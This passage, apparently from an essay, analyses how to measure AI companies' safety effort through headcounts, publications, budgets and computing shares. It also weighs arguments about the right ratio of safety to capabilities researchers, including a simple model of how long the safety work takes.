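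Safety staff are even harder to count when safety is spread across a company. Anthropic told Olson that safety was part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function". If the invented company closed its safety teams and made safety part of everybody's job, it could truthfully say that it has no safety staff, or that it has 1,000. If each employee spends 5% of the week on safety, it has 50 FTEs, but nobody would know that without records of how people spend their time. A low count is therefore weak evidence that such a company neglects safety. However, an employer that wanted to hide neglect could give the same explanation, and an outsider couldn't tell the difference. Publishing the number of hours spent on safety, or of problems found and fixed, would help more than publishing job titles.

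Headcounts also leave out work that AI systems do. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the average engineer there was contributing 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Some of that code may be padding, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. But 20 researchers with thousands of AI agents might get more done than 100 without them, so it matters whether safety staff get as much use of the agents as everyone else.

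### Papers, budgets and computing power

Counting people is difficult, but one could instead count what they publish. Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tried this for three companies, using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. An AI model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, and Finke fitted a curve to the results for each company. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. The decline at Anthropic surprised him, given the company's reputation.

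A reader pointed out that Anthropic posts much of its alignment research on a separate website, which Finke hadn't searched. His margins of error also overlapped or nearly did, so the ranking of the companies is doubtful. More seriously, companies publish safety research more freely than research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a company has ten safety projects and 90 capabilities projects, and publishes eight of each. Half its papers are about safety, although only a tenth of its projects are. DeepMind has the opposite problem because it publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with its chatbots. Those papers lower its safety share but don't show how it divides its work on language models.

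Across the whole field, papers are a somewhat better guide because most researchers publish their work. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers cited an estimate that 1% to 3% of AI papers are about safety. That would mean between 32 and 99 other papers for each safety paper. This range overlaps with the one from headcounts, though both depend on what counts as safety.

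Bengio and his co-authors also made the best-known funding proposal, which called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. That is at least one dollar for every two spent on everything else, which they considered comparable to the funding of capabilities. The fraction is based on a judgment that the two kinds of work deserve similar effort, not on an estimate of what the necessary safety research would cost.

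A company can assign a third of its researchers to safety and still spend much less than a third of its budget on it. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on its researchers and $9 billion on their computing power. If it moves a third of the researchers, on average pay, to safety and gives them 5% of the computing, it spends $0.33 billion plus $0.45 billion on safety, which is less than 8% of the total. Even if every researcher worked on safety, the company would have to give them 26% of the computing to reach a third. Olson writes that the real measure of a company's commitment is where it puts its money. Most of the money at AI companies goes into computers, so her count of people doesn't measure commitment by that standard. Anthropic's prospectus lists $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing.

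Barak would measure the computing power directly. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* he says only that the fixed share he wants for safety should be "sufficiently high". That share covers research, monitoring what models and users do, and measures to limit harm. He thinks monitoring might end up needing more computing power than producing the answers does. Safety would then use more than half of the computing power used to serve customers, a much larger share than a third of the research budget.

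A fixed share has an advantage over a fixed number of people because the safety staff grows automatically with the company. It also fits Barak's view that developers can't put off safety work until an AI can do it for them.

But a company could meet the target by running a needlessly large model as a monitor, which would raise the share without making anyone safer. Somebody would also still have to decide whether borderline cases, such as an RLHF training run, count as safety. OpenAI's 20% pledge showed that outsiders also need to know what total the percentage refers to and over what period. An auditor could check these things. Auditors already check how companies classify their spending, and those categories are no easier to define than safety.

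### What the right ratio would be

Many people who quote the ratio want more safety researchers relative to capabilities researchers. They usually argue that the next researcher adds most where few people work, because the first few take the most promising problems. If the value of a field grows with the logarithm of its size, each doubling adds the same value, and the value one more person adds is roughly inversely proportional to the field's size. If a doubling is also worth the same in both fields, then with 600 safety researchers and 30,000 capabilities researchers, the next safety researcher adds about 50 times as much as the next capabilities researcher.

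The argument depends mostly on that "if". People who accept the same headcount and the same logarithmic returns can still want different ratios. Someone who thinks doubling capabilities research would do 50 times as much good as doubling safety research can be content with one safety researcher for every 50 capabilities researchers. Someone who thinks the two doublings are equally valuable should want equal numbers, and someone who thinks faster progress in capabilities is harmful for now will want as many people as possible to switch to safety.

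Comparisons with other fields don't show how many people AI safety needs. A critic of the small numbers in AI safety noted that the UK alone had 690,900 full-time-equivalent green jobs in 2023, and that renewable energy employed 16.2 million people worldwide. Most of those people build and install things that others have already invented, so these figures are closer to a count of everyone who will ever apply a safety method than to a count of researchers. McAleese replied that the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people, while one person discovered the law of gravitation. He thought a few thousand talented people could make progress on a major technical problem. The critic answered that having too few people would be much worse than having too many, which is a good reason to aim high but doesn't justify any particular number.

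The argument from neglect also assumes that the next researcher will have something useful to do and someone to help her do it. The people MATS Research interviewed said this was often not true. A senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the quality of the work falls, and organisations ran short of supervisors even when they had money, so they hired mainly people who could work alone from the start. They especially wanted what the interviewer called research taste, the ability to pick a promising problem, keep it to a manageable size and know when to drop it.

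The 2026 review of hiring reached a similar conclusion. Many fellowships accepted fewer than 3% of applicants, and several took fewer people than they had room for. Research managers and experienced people to run organisations were especially hard to find. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide decided which AI safety projects should get grants, and some promising projects went unfunded because nobody had time to assess them. The review relied heavily on work by MATS Research, so the two sources are not independent. MATS Research describes its findings as impressions from interviews, and as a training organisation it has a stake in the subject.

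Suppose each senior researcher can supervise four juniors, and unsupervised juniors achieve nothing. A field with 100 seniors then has useful work for 400 juniors. A 401st junior would add nothing, but another senior would add her own work and let four more juniors contribute. Both recruits raise the headcount by one, so the headcount alone can't be used to estimate how much the next researcher would add.

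A shortage of supervisors limits how fast a field can grow, though, not how large it should eventually be. The shortage also exists partly because few people started early. Most of those able to supervise others in 2026 learned to do safety research years before, when, according to the timing claim, there was nothing useful to learn. This supports Ord's point that early recruits can train later ones, however useful their own early papers were. Companies can move experienced engineers into safety work much faster, but MATS Research found that they mostly do this to build safety methods into products, so people are still needed to devise the methods.

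AI may ease some of these limits and tighten others. According to MATS Research's interviews, junior engineers often accept bad AI-written code uncritically, while experienced ones notice the poor design and correct it. Most of the technical organisations expected that within two years they would have a greater need for people who can open up new lines of research, because AI would run more of the experiments. If they are right, the choice of people will become more important relative to their number.

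Some people reject comparing companies by their share of safety staff. One reader of Finke's analysis thought no company was doing safety work that could prevent its AI from killing everyone. The reader also thought the world would be slightly safer without the companies' safety teams, because it would be easier to get the companies shut down. On that view, a company with a third of its staff on safety is no better than one with 3%.

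For everyone else, the ratio that would be enough depends on two quantities that nobody has measured. Let C be the person-years of capabilities research it takes to build a dangerous system, and S the person-years of safety research it takes to make that system safe. There are c capabilities researchers and s safety researchers. Each capabilities researcher also contributes a fraction k of a safety researcher's work in the course of ordinary development. The system is finished after C/c years and the safety work after S/(s + kc) years. The safety work is finished in time if

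s/c ≥ S/C − k.

In the earlier example, a system took 1,000 person-years to build and 240 to make safe, and k was 4%. The ratio of safety to capabilities researchers then has to be at least 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.2, or one to five. If k were 24%, the company would need no safety specialists, and the integration claim would be right. If k were zero, it would need about one for every four capabilities researchers. With a staff ratio of 1 to 50 and k at 4%, the company would finish the safety work in time only if making the system safe took no more than 6% as much work as building it.

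The tests by Ren and colleagues suggest that k differs from problem to problem. General progress may contribute a lot to teaching a model what people consider wrong, but little or nothing to making it resist jailbreaks. A company with a respectable overall ratio could then have too many people on the first problem and too few on the second. The formula also assumes that twice as many people finish in half the time, which isn't true when experiments have to follow one another or when nobody is free to supervise the newcomers.
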